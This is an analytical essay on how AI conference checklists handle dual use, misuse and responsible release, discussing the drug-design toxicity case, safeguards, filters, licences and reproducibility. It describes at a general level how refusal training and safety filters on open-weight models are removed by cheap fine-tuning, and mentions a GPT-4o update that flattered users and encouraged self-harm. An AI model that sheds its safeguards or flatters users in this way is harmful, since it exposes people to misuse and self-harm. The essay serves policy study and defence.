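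A Swiss government laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited the company to speak about how people might misuse such technology. "The thought had never previously struck us", the team wrote in the article, which Ekins reproduces in his slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. They changed the model to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the known agents.

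Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, rightly concludes from this that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, but not that the new molecules were toxic. The team withheld details of the method, and according to Ekins, the journal's editor and reviewers cut more.

The table applies each definition to the original drug-design model, as if its developers were submitting a paper on it.

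| Definition | How direct must the harm be? | How severe? | How much modification? | Is the drug-design model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, NeurIPS item 10 | A direct path, for foundational work | No threshold | No limit | Yes |
| Dual use, ACL item A2 | Any benefit or harm, including from errors | No threshold | No limit | Yes, even if nobody could reverse it |
| Dual use research of concern, US 2024 | Experts would expect it with non-trivial likelihood | Significant threat | None or minor | Arguably by the definition, but not by the oversight rules |
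| Dangerous gain-of-function research, US 2026 | Work with a biological agent, aimed at or substantially risking a listed outcome | Significant negative societal consequences | No test | No |
| Dual-use items, EU export control | Capable of civilian and military use | No threshold | No limit | Yes by the wording; a licence depends on the control lists |
| Dual use, Kaffee and colleagues | Malicious reuse | Any perceived harm to members of a group | No limit | Yes, if someone reuses it maliciously |

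The 2024 US definition is the hardest one to apply to the model. Pharmaceutical research counts as life science, and reversing one part of a scoring rule is surely a minor modification. It is less clear whether the potential harm is severe enough, because the model produces only designs. Even if the model met the definition, the mandatory rules would not have covered it, since they applied to listed biological agents and toxins, and synthetic nerve agents are neither. The current US policy on dangerous biology, issued in 2026, excludes the example NeurIPS recommends for understanding dual use for the same reason and because the work was purely computational.

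Unlike the model, the exercise itself does not count as dual use under Kaffee and colleagues' definition, because Urbina and colleagues reused the software to warn people. They only showed that others could reuse it to cause harm. The definition would also exclude a company that built a generator of toxic molecules from the start, because the harmful use would be the primary one. This is a good reason for a form to ask about more than dual use.

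None of the six definitions covers how much the research adds to existing dangers. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. The drug-design team also acknowledged that their software resembled open-source programs that anyone could obtain. Both points suggest that publishing the team's model would have added little risk. There was still reason to mention the risk in the paper, because readers who build similar models may not have thought of it either.

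### Questions about particular hazards

Some researchers have tried to replace general terms with specific questions. Kaffee and colleagues began with an anonymous 2022 survey of language researchers. Their draft definition of dual use covered any task that people could intentionally use for a harmful secondary purpose. Of the 48 people who completed the survey, 56% agreed with the definition, but most found it too vague and wanted clearer meanings for "task" and "harmful". While 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse.

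These figures come from a small and self-selected sample. Another 208 people started the survey without finishing it, and nearly all of the 48 worked in Europe or North America. People who worry about misuse were probably likelier to persevere, so the field as a whole may think about it less than the survey suggests. (One respondent who did finish wrote "Please don't ruin science.")

Kaffee and colleagues turned the answers into eight questions, meant for addition to existing forms such as the ACL's:

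1. Did the authors explicitly outline the intended use of what they created?
2. Could companies or governments use it for surveillance?
3. Could anyone use it for military purposes?
4. Could anyone use it to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups?
5. Could anyone use it to manipulate people, for instance through disinformation?
6. Did the authors use institutional or other resources to limit misuse?
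7. Had their institution given them ethics training that covered misuse?
8. Did their institution's ethics board review and approve the work for dual use?

The first question would clear up much of the confusion over unintentional misuse, because nobody can identify a departure from an intended use until the authors have stated that use. ACL Rolling Review already asks about intended use in item B3, but separately from risks. Questions 2 to 5 are less successful because they ask whether anyone "can" use the work for a purpose, with no threshold of likelihood or severity. Anyone submitting a general language model would have to answer yes to all four. The answer on military use would be yes for both the drug-design model and a better route planner. Kaffee and colleagues left out crime as too broad, so no question directly covers fraud.

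Hendrycks and Mazeika designed their "x-risk sheet" for a narrower group, AI safety researchers. It has fifteen questions about existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, with a reason for each question. The first eight are about the long-term effect of the research. The next six are about whether the research improves safety more than it improves general AI capabilities, and the last is for clarifications.

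A specific question can bring out a side effect that few authors would mention if asked about "societal impact". One worked example is the sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. Question 10 asks for "a way in which this hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". According to the answer, the team had modified a widely used software library to make a language model generate text more efficiently, which contributes slightly to general capabilities. The sheet treats the effect as minor because similar tools already existed.

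The sheet would not work as a general conference form. Its opening questions ask how the research reduces existential risk, which a drug-design paper normally doesn't aim to do. The drug-design authors might also truthfully leave out chemical weapons, which could kill many people without threatening humanity's future. But the format of question 10 would suit almost any paper. It presupposes some route to harm and asks authors to describe one, whereas a yes/no question lets them stop at "no".

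More recent proposals are narrower. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) takes the phrase "of concern", which biologists apply to research projects, and applies it to the capabilities of AI models. This suits a conference better, because its authors release models. The military disclosure field that *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* proposed in 2026 is also narrow, covering a single hazard. NeurIPS and the ACL have not added either kind of question to their checklists.

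### Would a sharper definition help?

The drug-design case is the best argument for asking more specific questions about misuse. The researchers had spent decades in the field, and had even worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, but they considered misuse only when someone asked them about their own technology. The organisers of the Swiss conference have noticed the same effect. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, speakers often feel that the invitation encourages them to reflect on misuse beforehand. This evidence is anecdotal, and an invitation to address weapons experts prompts more thought than item 10 on a sixteen-item checklist. Still, it suggests that a specific question can lead researchers to consider misuse when a general one has not.

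Unlike a pointed question, though, a sharp definition also lets authors stop thinking once their work falls outside it. If NeurIPS adopted the 2026 US wording, the drug-design authors could correctly answer that their work was purely computational and involved no biological agent. Under Kaffee and colleagues' definition, researchers who built a biased translation system could answer that nobody had reused it maliciously. Both answers would be accurate, and both papers would be published with less discussion of harm than the present vague wording prompts.

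Recent US experience also shows that rewriting a definition doesn't guarantee clarity. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the new policy as "a single, clear standard". But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear its vague wording will complicate the rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

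Tuberculosis research illustrates the trade-off between listing specific pathogens and defining risky research more broadly. The 2024 policy excluded the tuberculosis bacterium from its list of pathogens. In 2025, the government suspended 40 projects under the broader gain-of-function approach, and Huxiu reports that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A list can exempt such research, but it also misses any dangerous agent that nobody has thought to include.

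The government can at least check how researchers apply its definition. Under the 2026 policy, researchers must attest in writing whether their work falls within it, and an independent body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. An institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years over a violation. Conference authors apply definitions to their own work with far less scrutiny. A narrow definition is riskier there, because an author who interprets it conveniently will usually go unnoticed.

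Resnik, a philosopher whom Kaffee and colleagues cite, argued that a definition of dual use should be neither so narrow that it limits what people consider nor so broad that the risks become unmanageable. A single definition probably can't meet both conditions on a conference form, because items 10 and 11 have different purposes. Item 10 requires only a discussion, so a broad definition just means the author writes a few more sentences. Item 11 calls for restrictions on a release, which can prevent other researchers from getting access, so authors need to know when it applies.

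The biologists' two terms are a better model than the current wording of either form. For item 10, NeurIPS could keep its three situations and separate deliberate misuse from use outside the stated scope. The ACL could do the same and drop the words "dual use". For item 11, NeurIPS could replace "misuse or dual-use" with a test of whether someone could use the released model, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm.

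Applied to software, "little modification" would exclude much less than it does in biology. Altering a pathogen takes a laboratory and skill, while altering a model may take only one changed line of code or a short period of further training. Which releases qualify would therefore have to depend mostly on the severity of the harm and how much the model adds to what is already available.

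## Which releases need safeguards, and what counts as one?

Item 11 of the 2026 checklist concerns what authors release. NeurIPS asks whether the paper describes safeguards for the "responsible release" of any data or models that carry "a high risk for misuse". The examples in brackets are "pre-trained language models, image generators, or scraped datasets". Four notes follow the question:

- N/A means that the paper "poses no such risks".
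- Models with a high risk of "misuse or dual-use" should come with "necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use". For example, authors could make users accept usage guidelines or restrictions before they get access, or implement safety filters.
- Datasets scraped from the internet "could pose safety risks", and authors "should describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images".
- NeurIPS recognises that "providing effective safeguards is challenging" and that many papers do not need them, but it encourages authors to "make a best faith effort".

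The notes cover less than the question does. The one on controlled use covers only models, and the one on scraped data mentions only images, so neither gives specific advice on scraped text, such as forum posts containing names and addresses. Item 11 also leaves out code, so a program that automates attacks on other people's systems seems to fall outside it unless the authors also release a model or dataset.

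"Best faith effort" looks like a blend of "best effort" and "good faith". It requires effort rather than success, which is reasonable if no effective safeguard exists. But reviewers see only a description of the safeguard, so they cannot tell how much effort went into it. Even a keyword filter built in an afternoon could have a respectable description.

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics repeats the rule for high-risk models and adds one for security research. Authors whose paper exposes a vulnerability should follow the system owner's procedures for responsible disclosure, which usually means telling the owner privately and giving them time to fix it. The Code also calls for stronger protection of sensitive data, such as medical records.

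### When is the risk high?

NeurIPS does not define "high risk", but the term presumably does not cover every language model, since NeurIPS says many papers need no safeguards.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a more useful test, marginal risk, which is how far a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For a fine-tuned model (an existing model that somebody has trained further), the obvious comparison is with the original. Fine-tuning a public model to summarise court judgments adds almost no risk, but fine-tuning it to write convincing phishing emails adds some, even though the original could write clumsy ones. The test's weakness is that each release in a long series can add a little risk to the one before, so every release passes while the total risk grows.

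N/A is the right answer for a paper like *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied the inner workings of public models, released no new assets and wrote that they did not believe their work posed such risks.

Other authors choose N/A because they limit who can get their models or data. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) answers N/A on the grounds that any high-risk models "have not been and will not be publicly released". *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), which models a type of fusion device, also answers N/A. Its training data is available only to people who sign an agreement with the facility that owns the data, and the authors will share the trained model on reasonable request.

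These answers are defensible, because item 11 is about responsible release and the authors are not releasing the assets. But withholding a model is the most effective safeguard, and these answers make it look the same on the form as having nothing to safeguard. Counting "yes" answers to measure caution will therefore miss some of the most cautious authors. A "yes" with the same justification would be clearer.

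### Terms of use and gated access

Usage terms are the easiest safeguard to add. Researchers state what people may do with the model, what they may not do and whether they may pass it on, and attach these terms to the download as a licence, a contract or a page of documentation. Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder organisation that has published guidance on releasing risky research, acknowledges that such terms may not deter malicious users but thinks they can limit applications the researcher never intended. The terms therefore help against accidental misuse, though a dishonest user can ignore them. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) answers "yes" to item 11 because its documentation describes acceptable uses of the code, data and trained models.

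Under gated access, applicants give their name, institution and purpose, and the authors decide whether to send them the files. This keeps out casual abusers, but vetting is difficult because anyone can claim to be a researcher. Anyone who receives a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also pass copies to someone the authors would have refused.

Authors can avoid that problem by keeping the weights on their own server. Users send prompts and get back outputs, and the authors can limit the number of requests or close an account. But somebody has to pay for the server and run it long after the paper has appeared, which many university groups cannot promise.

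### Filters

"Safety filter" can mean a separate program that reads the user's prompt, the model's reply or both, and blocks anything it classes as harmful. This can work well on a company's server. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes disabling the filter as "trivial" once the weights are public, because users can run the model without it.

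Developers can instead train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Users can train this behaviour away, though they cannot delete it as they could a separate program. Developers of tamper-resistant models often report that their defences survive thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. But Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers test these defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps, each a small update to the model's weights. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. People have already fine-tuned thousands of public text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

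Well-meaning users can weaken safeguards too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself releases open-weight models.

Filtering the training data is a longer-lasting safeguard. Developers remove dangerous documents before training so that the model never learns their contents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls careful curation of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

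The evidence for filtering training data is encouraging but mixed. Casper and colleagues describe one project whose filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Such filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. It has worked less well against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, and one version was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. A model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer.

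Most conference authors start from a model somebody else has trained, so they usually can't use the most durable safeguard, which is filtering the data that model was trained on. They can filter their own fine-tuning data, but they can't remove what the original model has already learned.

For datasets, filtering means deleting harmful items before release. Some authors withhold the data altogether. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) studies methods for removing sexual and other unsafe content from image generators. On the paper's checklist form, the authors say that they avoid distributing raw explicit images and offer tools for building the dataset "under appropriate ethical oversight". Their answer doesn't explain how they would stop someone from using the tools without oversight.

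### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, authors first publish a weaker version or give the full one to a small group. They watch what people do with it, fix what they can and then decide whether to widen access. Partnership on AI distinguishes this from a timed release, where authors announce a date, and an "evented" release, where they wait for an event such as another group coming close to publishing similar work.

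The argument for releasing a model in stages is that developers can open a closed model later but cannot close one they have already opened. A stage is useful only if its results could change the release decision. If authors have not decided what would make them stop, staging merely delays the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that release decisions should depend on "concrete, testable safety criteria".

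Monitoring a model is simple while it runs on the developer's servers. The developer can log requests, look for patterns of abuse and ban the people responsible, or withdraw the model if it turns out to be harmful. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

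Authors who release weights publicly can still count downloads and sometimes trace the models derived from theirs. Statistical tests can indicate whether two models were developed independently, and developers can build an identifying watermark into the weights. These methods help researchers learn where a model has spread, but they do not stop anyone from using it.

None of the measures NeurIPS names in item 11 will stop a determined and competent person who already has the weights, but they can still be worthwhile. Partnership on AI argues that inconvenience reduces the number of people able and willing to misuse the work and gives others time to prepare. Tse and colleagues add that only well-resourced groups can run and modify the largest open models. That is less reassuring for conference papers, because university groups typically fine-tune small models, which are cheap to run, though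 also less capable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its second update, called techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models "immature", and according to the Singapore report, prevention alone is not enough once weights are public. The most important decision is therefore whether to publish the weights at all. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that government bodies have recognised restricting the release of frontier weights as one of the strongest possible safeguards. NeurIPS ought to name restricted release in item 11, which would also give authors who withhold a model a reason to answer "yes".

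### Publishing a defence with an attack

Item 10 of the NeurIPS checklist suggests "providing defenses in addition to attacks" as a way to mitigate harm. Suppose researchers find a prompt that makes a commercial chatbot reveal other users' data. They tell the company, wait for a repair that stops the attack from working on that chatbot, and then publish the attack together with a method for blocking it.

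The procedure depends on having someone to tell. Partnership on AI gives the example of a method for making realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight that no vendor can repair. The researchers could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but they would have to check who those people were, and the warning might spread the idea.

Open-weight models pose a similar problem. Their developer can publish a corrected version, but as Tse and colleagues point out, the correction only helps if people who built on the old version adopt the new one. An attack on an open model may therefore keep working for years after researchers have disclosed it responsibly.

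Authors can also publish their findings but restrict access to the attack itself. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a paper on debates between language models, has a gated release plan for its "convince-wrong templates", apparently prompts for talking a model into a wrong answer. The justification on its form is unusually careful to state that the plan covers evaluation materials and not a deployed model.

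### Openness against restriction

Other parts of the checklist encourage authors to release more. Under item 4, NeurIPS requires every submission to offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". For example, authors who present a new language model should give other researchers a way to use or rebuild it. NeurIPS also asks for open access to data and code under item 5, but authors may answer "no". Reviewers cannot reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark.

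The Code of Ethics contains the same tension. Its measures for reducing harm include putting safeguards on risky models and making code, weights and other details accessible so that outsiders can examine them. Both are sensible, because restricting a model makes misuse harder, while opening it lets independent researchers find faults that its developers missed or concealed. Some research on how models work also requires access to the weights.

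Authors can often restrict access to their work and still let others check it. Under item 4 of its checklist, NeurIPS lets authors limit access to a closed model, for instance to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to verify the results. During review, authors can put sensitive data in the supplementary file, which the NeurIPS handbook requires reviewers to keep confidential. However, the file is limited to 100MB, which is too small for the weights of most language models.

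The conflict is harder to avoid when the instructions are the dangerous part. If a paper explains how to turn a drug-design model into a generator of nerve agents, withholding the finished model achieves little. The authors can leave out the crucial steps, but then other researchers cannot reproduce the result. The template warns authors against answering "no" on item 4 but not on item 11, and NeurIPS has no rule about which takes priority. Authors have to decide for themselves, and disclosing more is usually safer for their paper.

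Partnership on AI describes a worse version of this, in which a conference requires all data to be public and rejects a paper because the team withheld its training data for safety reasons. NeurIPS is more flexible. But Partnership on AI also describes the opposite abuse, in which a company uses responsible publication as an excuse to protect its intellectual property. Reviewers would struggle to tell such an excuse from a genuine concern if they had only a two-sentence justification.

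An author with a genuine concern should answer items 4, 5 and 11 together. The answer to item 4 could be "yes", because registered researchers can test the model. Item 5 would be "no", with the risk given as the reason, and item 11 would be "yes", with a pointer to the conditions of access. Reviewers could then see that the code was withheld as part of the safeguard.

### A proposal to make secrecy cost something

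*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to handle the conflict for papers claiming that a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough, adequately protected or below some threshold of danger. Companies and governments rely on such claims when deciding what to deploy, but developers routinely withhold the evidence. For example, a developer may report that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts without publishing the prompts or the scoring rules.

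Authors would list each safety claim in their paper, state exactly which model version they tested and under what conditions, and assign the claim to a tier.

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone, with enough material to rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy | Strong but qualified conclusions |
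| Claim-restricted | Nobody outside; the authors explain why | Background only, and not a conclusion that the model is safe to release |

This scheme is attractive because it would give authors a reason to withhold less. They could keep dangerous material private, but the less they let others check, the less they could conclude.

NeurIPS would begin by adding five questions to the checklist, none of which are in the 2026 template. The first would be whether the paper makes a frontier safety claim, and most authors could stop there. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would examine confidential evidence for at most five papers, spending an estimated 40 to 60 hours on each. In the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing their tier, and authors who claimed in bad faith to need secrecy could face desk rejection.

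Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. One is that safety-sensitive material cannot be released. They reply that the controlled tier does not require public release, and that medical ethics boards and security teams already examine confidential material. This reply is convincing for a set of prompts that a panel can read in a secure environment. Another objection is that a laboratory test may not predict how a model behaves in use. The statement of test conditions they require would make that limitation visible but would not remove it.

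They also concede that the panel could leak secrets or be influenced by the companies it examines, because few people are qualified and some of them have worked with those companies. Their remedies include fixed terms, logs of who opened what, and a rule that members step aside if they have collaborated with the authors in the past five years. A rule this strict could leave the panel short of experts.

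The remaining objections are that companies may not need a conference's approval and that stricter rules may drive them to publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit papers because peer review gives them credibility, and that a company unable to share evidence even in confidence has revealed something about its claim. This fairly defends NeurIPS's standards, but the company could still make the same claim in its own report without peer review, and the public might then know less.

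The scheme would also handle only five papers a year, which is very few for a conference of this size. It governs what authors may conclude, so it would not determine whether they should publish a model's weights.

### A weak answer and a strong one

Imagine a team that fine-tunes a public language model to write persuasive health messages. It wants to release the new weights together with 500,000 images scraped from health campaigns and social media. Someone could use the model to write disinformation about vaccines, and the images may include patients, children or explicit material. A weak answer to item 11 might be:

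> Yes. We release both assets under a licence that forbids harmful use, and we filtered the images for unsafe content.

Every word may be true, but a reader cannot tell what the filter looked for, how much it missed or why a propagandist would obey the licence. A stronger answer is hardly longer, because the template allows only a sentence or two and the details belong in the paper:

> Yes. Only vetted researchers can obtain the weights, and Section 6 reports how easily further training can make the model produce disinformation. Appendix D gives the number of images each filter removed, our estimate of what remains, our treatment of faces and the procedure for removal requests.

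For Section 6, the team should first measure the marginal risk by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same requests for disinformation and comparing the results. If the fine-tuned model is no more persuasive, restricting access to it achieves little and the team could release it openly. If it is more persuasive, the team should explain who vets applicants, on what grounds, and who will vet them after the student who built the model leaves. The team should also try to remove the safeguards through further training and report the result. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developers had reported such a test before release.

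For the images, the team could follow the approach Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) took in *MONET* when they released 103.8 million pairs of images and captions. They first removed 1.29 million images missing from a vetted version of one of their sources. They then ran three detectors for sexual or otherwise unsafe content and deleted any image that at least one flagged, which removed another 1.19 million. Finally, they took a small set of known unsafe images and inspected the 100 nearest matches in the collection by hand. They found no more unsafe images but warn that offensive material may remain.

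A random check after filtering would let the team estimate how many unsafe images remain. If the team inspects *n* randomly chosen images and finds no unsafe ones, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For 3,000 images, that limit is 0.1%, so a set of 500,000 could still contain up to 500 unsafe images even though the check found none.

Aubin and colleagues did not blur faces, but they provide the position of each face so that users can blur it. People in the images can ask to be removed, but only the latest version of the dataset reflects removals. Older versions stay online for reproducibility, so anyone can still download the removed photographs. The health team would do better to delete old versions and publish a list of the item numbers removed, so that other researchers can account for any difference in results.

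Real answers vary just as widely. *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025), on a type of generative model, gives only this justification on its form, "Yes, our code will be released with Licences." The answer mentions no risk or forbidden use, and it is about code, which item 11 does not cover. The answer for *ScaleCap* (2025), on image captioning, is closer to the invented weak answer. It promises "an appropriate license to prevent improper use" and cites an appendix on filtering out harmful images, so a reader can check at least part of it.

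*HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots to work around people, has a much better answer. The team blurred every face in the public release, stored names and consent forms separately under restricted access, set up a takedown procedure with explicit timelines, and documented all of this in an appendix. Participants could use the takedown procedure because they had signed consent forms and knew they were in the dataset. It would be of little use to people whose photographs had been scraped without their knowledge.

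## Why does the form ask about licences?

The team with 500,000 health images also needs the right to pass them on, because the photographs belong to other people. Filtering the images, however well, does not remove that need. Items 12 and 13 of the NeurIPS checklist cover that right and what other researchers need to know before they use the dataset.

### Credit, permission and documentation

Item 12 covers material that authors take from others. NeurIPS expects them to cite the paper behind each dataset, model or code package, state the version they used, name its licence and follow its terms. If they scraped a website, they should state its copyright and terms of service. If they repackage a dataset, they should give the original licence and any new one. Anything they release should come with a licence, copyright information and terms of use. ICML's 2024 guidelines use nearly the same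 wording.

The ACL form divides these duties among items B1 (credit), B2 (licences and terms) and B3 (intended use), and goes further in places. For a benchmark such as GLUE, which combines several language tasks, ACL Rolling Review asks authors to credit the creators of every part. Authors who use data without consent should argue for a legal basis, such as research in the public interest under EU data protection law. Under B3, authors should discuss whether their use matches what the creators intended, and anything derived from data obtained for research should stay in research. For example, a group that gets hospital notes for a study should not sell a model trained on them.

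Item 13 covers new assets that authors release. NeurIPS asks them to document these assets in structured templates that cover training, licence and limitations, and to discuss whether and how they obtained consent from the people whose material they used. The best-known template for data is the datasheet, in which creators explain why they made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is for and who maintains it. The equivalent for models is the model card, which reports performance, ideally broken down by demographic group, along with limitations and ethical considerations.

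In the main track, authors can choose their template. NeurIPS (2026) is stricter in its separate evaluations and datasets track, where anyone who contributes a dataset must supply a Croissant file, a machine-readable description of the data. The required details include known biases, limitations, sensitive information and intended use. Software checks that the fields are present and gives reviewers a report, but it cannot verify that the stated biases are the real ones, so reviewers have to judge the content.

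Authors may have to avoid a dataset even if they have a valid licence for it. NeurIPS expects them, under its Code of Ethics, to confirm with the creators that a dataset is still available. It prohibits the use of withdrawn datasets except for audits or critical assessment, and keeps a list of those it knows about. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so a researcher with an old copy may still have legal permission to use data that the Code prohibits. The prohibition is sensible when, for example, creators discover private photographs in a dataset that thousands of people have already downloaded.

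### Permission and restraint

In item 12, a licence is evidence that authors had the right to use what other people made. Under the Code, a licence is also meant to restrain whoever uses the work next. NeurIPS wants authors who release data or models to state intended uses and limitations in the licence, "in order to prevent misuse or inappropriate use".

Standard open licences set terms of use but do not prohibit misuse. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose, provided they keep the licence text and required notices, so a propagandist who keeps them complies in full. This is deliberate, because the Open Source Definition, the usual standard for open source, rules out discrimination against any group of people or field of endeavour. Non-commercial licences prohibit commercial use, but this does little to limit disinformation, which people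 often distribute for free.

An author who puts an MIT licence on a model that writes persuasive health messages can therefore truthfully answer "yes" to item 12 and still fall short of the Code.

### Licences that forbid particular uses

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, proposed licences that allow sharing but forbid specified uses. They wanted an option between unrestricted release and no release. One co-author, Brent Hecht, had led the 2018 proposal on peer review. Under their sample licence, adapted from Apache 2.0, users agree not to "enable the distribution of untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", among other things. Users must also include the whole licence with any copy they pass on, so that the restrictions apply to later recipients too.

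Some of the sample clauses address accidental misuse. One forbids using a weather model outside the northeastern United States, because it was trained on data from that region and forecasts very poorly elsewhere. Another forbids using an image-captioning model to assist blind users, because a wrong description could endanger them. Usage terms work best on honest users, so these clauses probably do more good than a ban on propaganda.

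These licences spread quickly. The best-known family is RAIL, short for Responsible AI Licenses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, counted RAIL licences on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. These licences covered 1% of licensed model repositories in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24.0%, or 41,700 repositories, in January 2024. Text-to-image models made up the largest group, after Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, adopted such a licence. Not every repository reflects a separate decision about misuse, because people who build on a RAIL model have to keep its restrictions. By downloads, RAIL ranked only fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

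The share seems to have stopped growing since then. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found machine-learning licences on 114,797 models in April 2025, or 19.0% of those with a licence. Their category is broader than RAIL, so the RAIL share has, if anything, fallen further from 24.0%, although the number of models has clearly grown. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) still describes AI-specific licences as "a substantial share" of those on Hugging Face.

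McDuff and colleagues also compared seven licences and sorted their restrictions into 22 clauses. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most covered privacy. Only some restricted medical or military uses. The clauses mention nuclear weapons but, like the conference forms, omit biological and chemical ones. McDuff and colleagues want a standard core with optional clauses for particular fields, because users struggle to compare many similar licences. One of the seven, AI Pubs RAIL, is available to authors at AAAI, another large AI conference, and permits only research use. The better-known OpenRAIL licences allow any use they don't specifically forbid, including commercial use.

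### Can anyone enforce them?

An owner must first discover a violation, but text from a language model usually doesn't show which model produced it. The owner then has to go to court or arbitration. Contractor and colleagues admit that an independent developer would struggle to act against a large corporation, and suggest public lists of violations and help from volunteer lawyers. Their sample licence would also let the owner demand that a violator destroy every copy.

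The better argument for behavioural-use licences is that they deter misuse. Company lawyers read licences before engineers use the software, and they tend to avoid expensive disputes. Such a licence might therefore keep a model out of a surveillance company's product even if the model's owner could never afford to sue. That is a real benefit, but only when the user can be identified and has something to lose.

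The law on enforcing licence restrictions is only partly settled. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) note that US courts have treated open-source conditions as enforceable under copyright, and that a French appeal court awarded substantial damages in 2024 for violations of the GPL, a widely used open-source licence. These cases involved ordinary open-source conditions, so they don't establish that a court would uphold a ban on "propaganda", a term judges might interpret differently. The paper also cites an argument by Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley that many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are legally weaker than conditions in the licence itself. Authors who want to forbid a use should therefore put the ban in the licence, not just on the download page.

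Vague restrictions are an old problem in licences. The licence for JSON, a common data format, requires that people use the software "for Good, not Evil", and Contractor and colleagues observe that most users can convince themselves they comply. A longer list of forbidden uses is clearer but makes the licence harder to combine with others. Version 3 of the GPL does not let people add restrictions to code they received under it, so authors who build on such code cannot attach behavioural clauses to the result. Apache 2.0 allows new terms on derived works.

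The restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 study of two million Hugging Face models, found that when people who adapt Google's Gemma models change the licence, they most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions on use.

Jewitt and colleagues reported in 2025 that only 0.4% of software applications using a model under a machine-learning licence kept that type of licence. They counted 35.5% of all links between models and applications as violations. That figure depends heavily on their rules, since the European Commission's compatibility rules gave 3.2% for the same stage. The 35.5% figure may also be too high, because a program that downloads a model when it runs does not redistribute the model, and its own code can have a different licence. Still, someone who reads the application's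 licence will usually learn nothing about the model's forbidden uses.

### How far to trust a licence label

Authors can only respect licence terms they can find. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning. Annotators gathered licence information from GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code and other sites, then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, not just the accompanying code. They sorted the datasets by permitted use (commercial, non-commercial, academic only or unspecified) and applied the strictest licence when a dataset had several.

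The last row of this table comes from adding up the audit's published counts. It covers the 432 datasets whose creators had limited them to non-commercial or academic use.

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence given | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Same category as the audit found | 43% | 35% | 54% |
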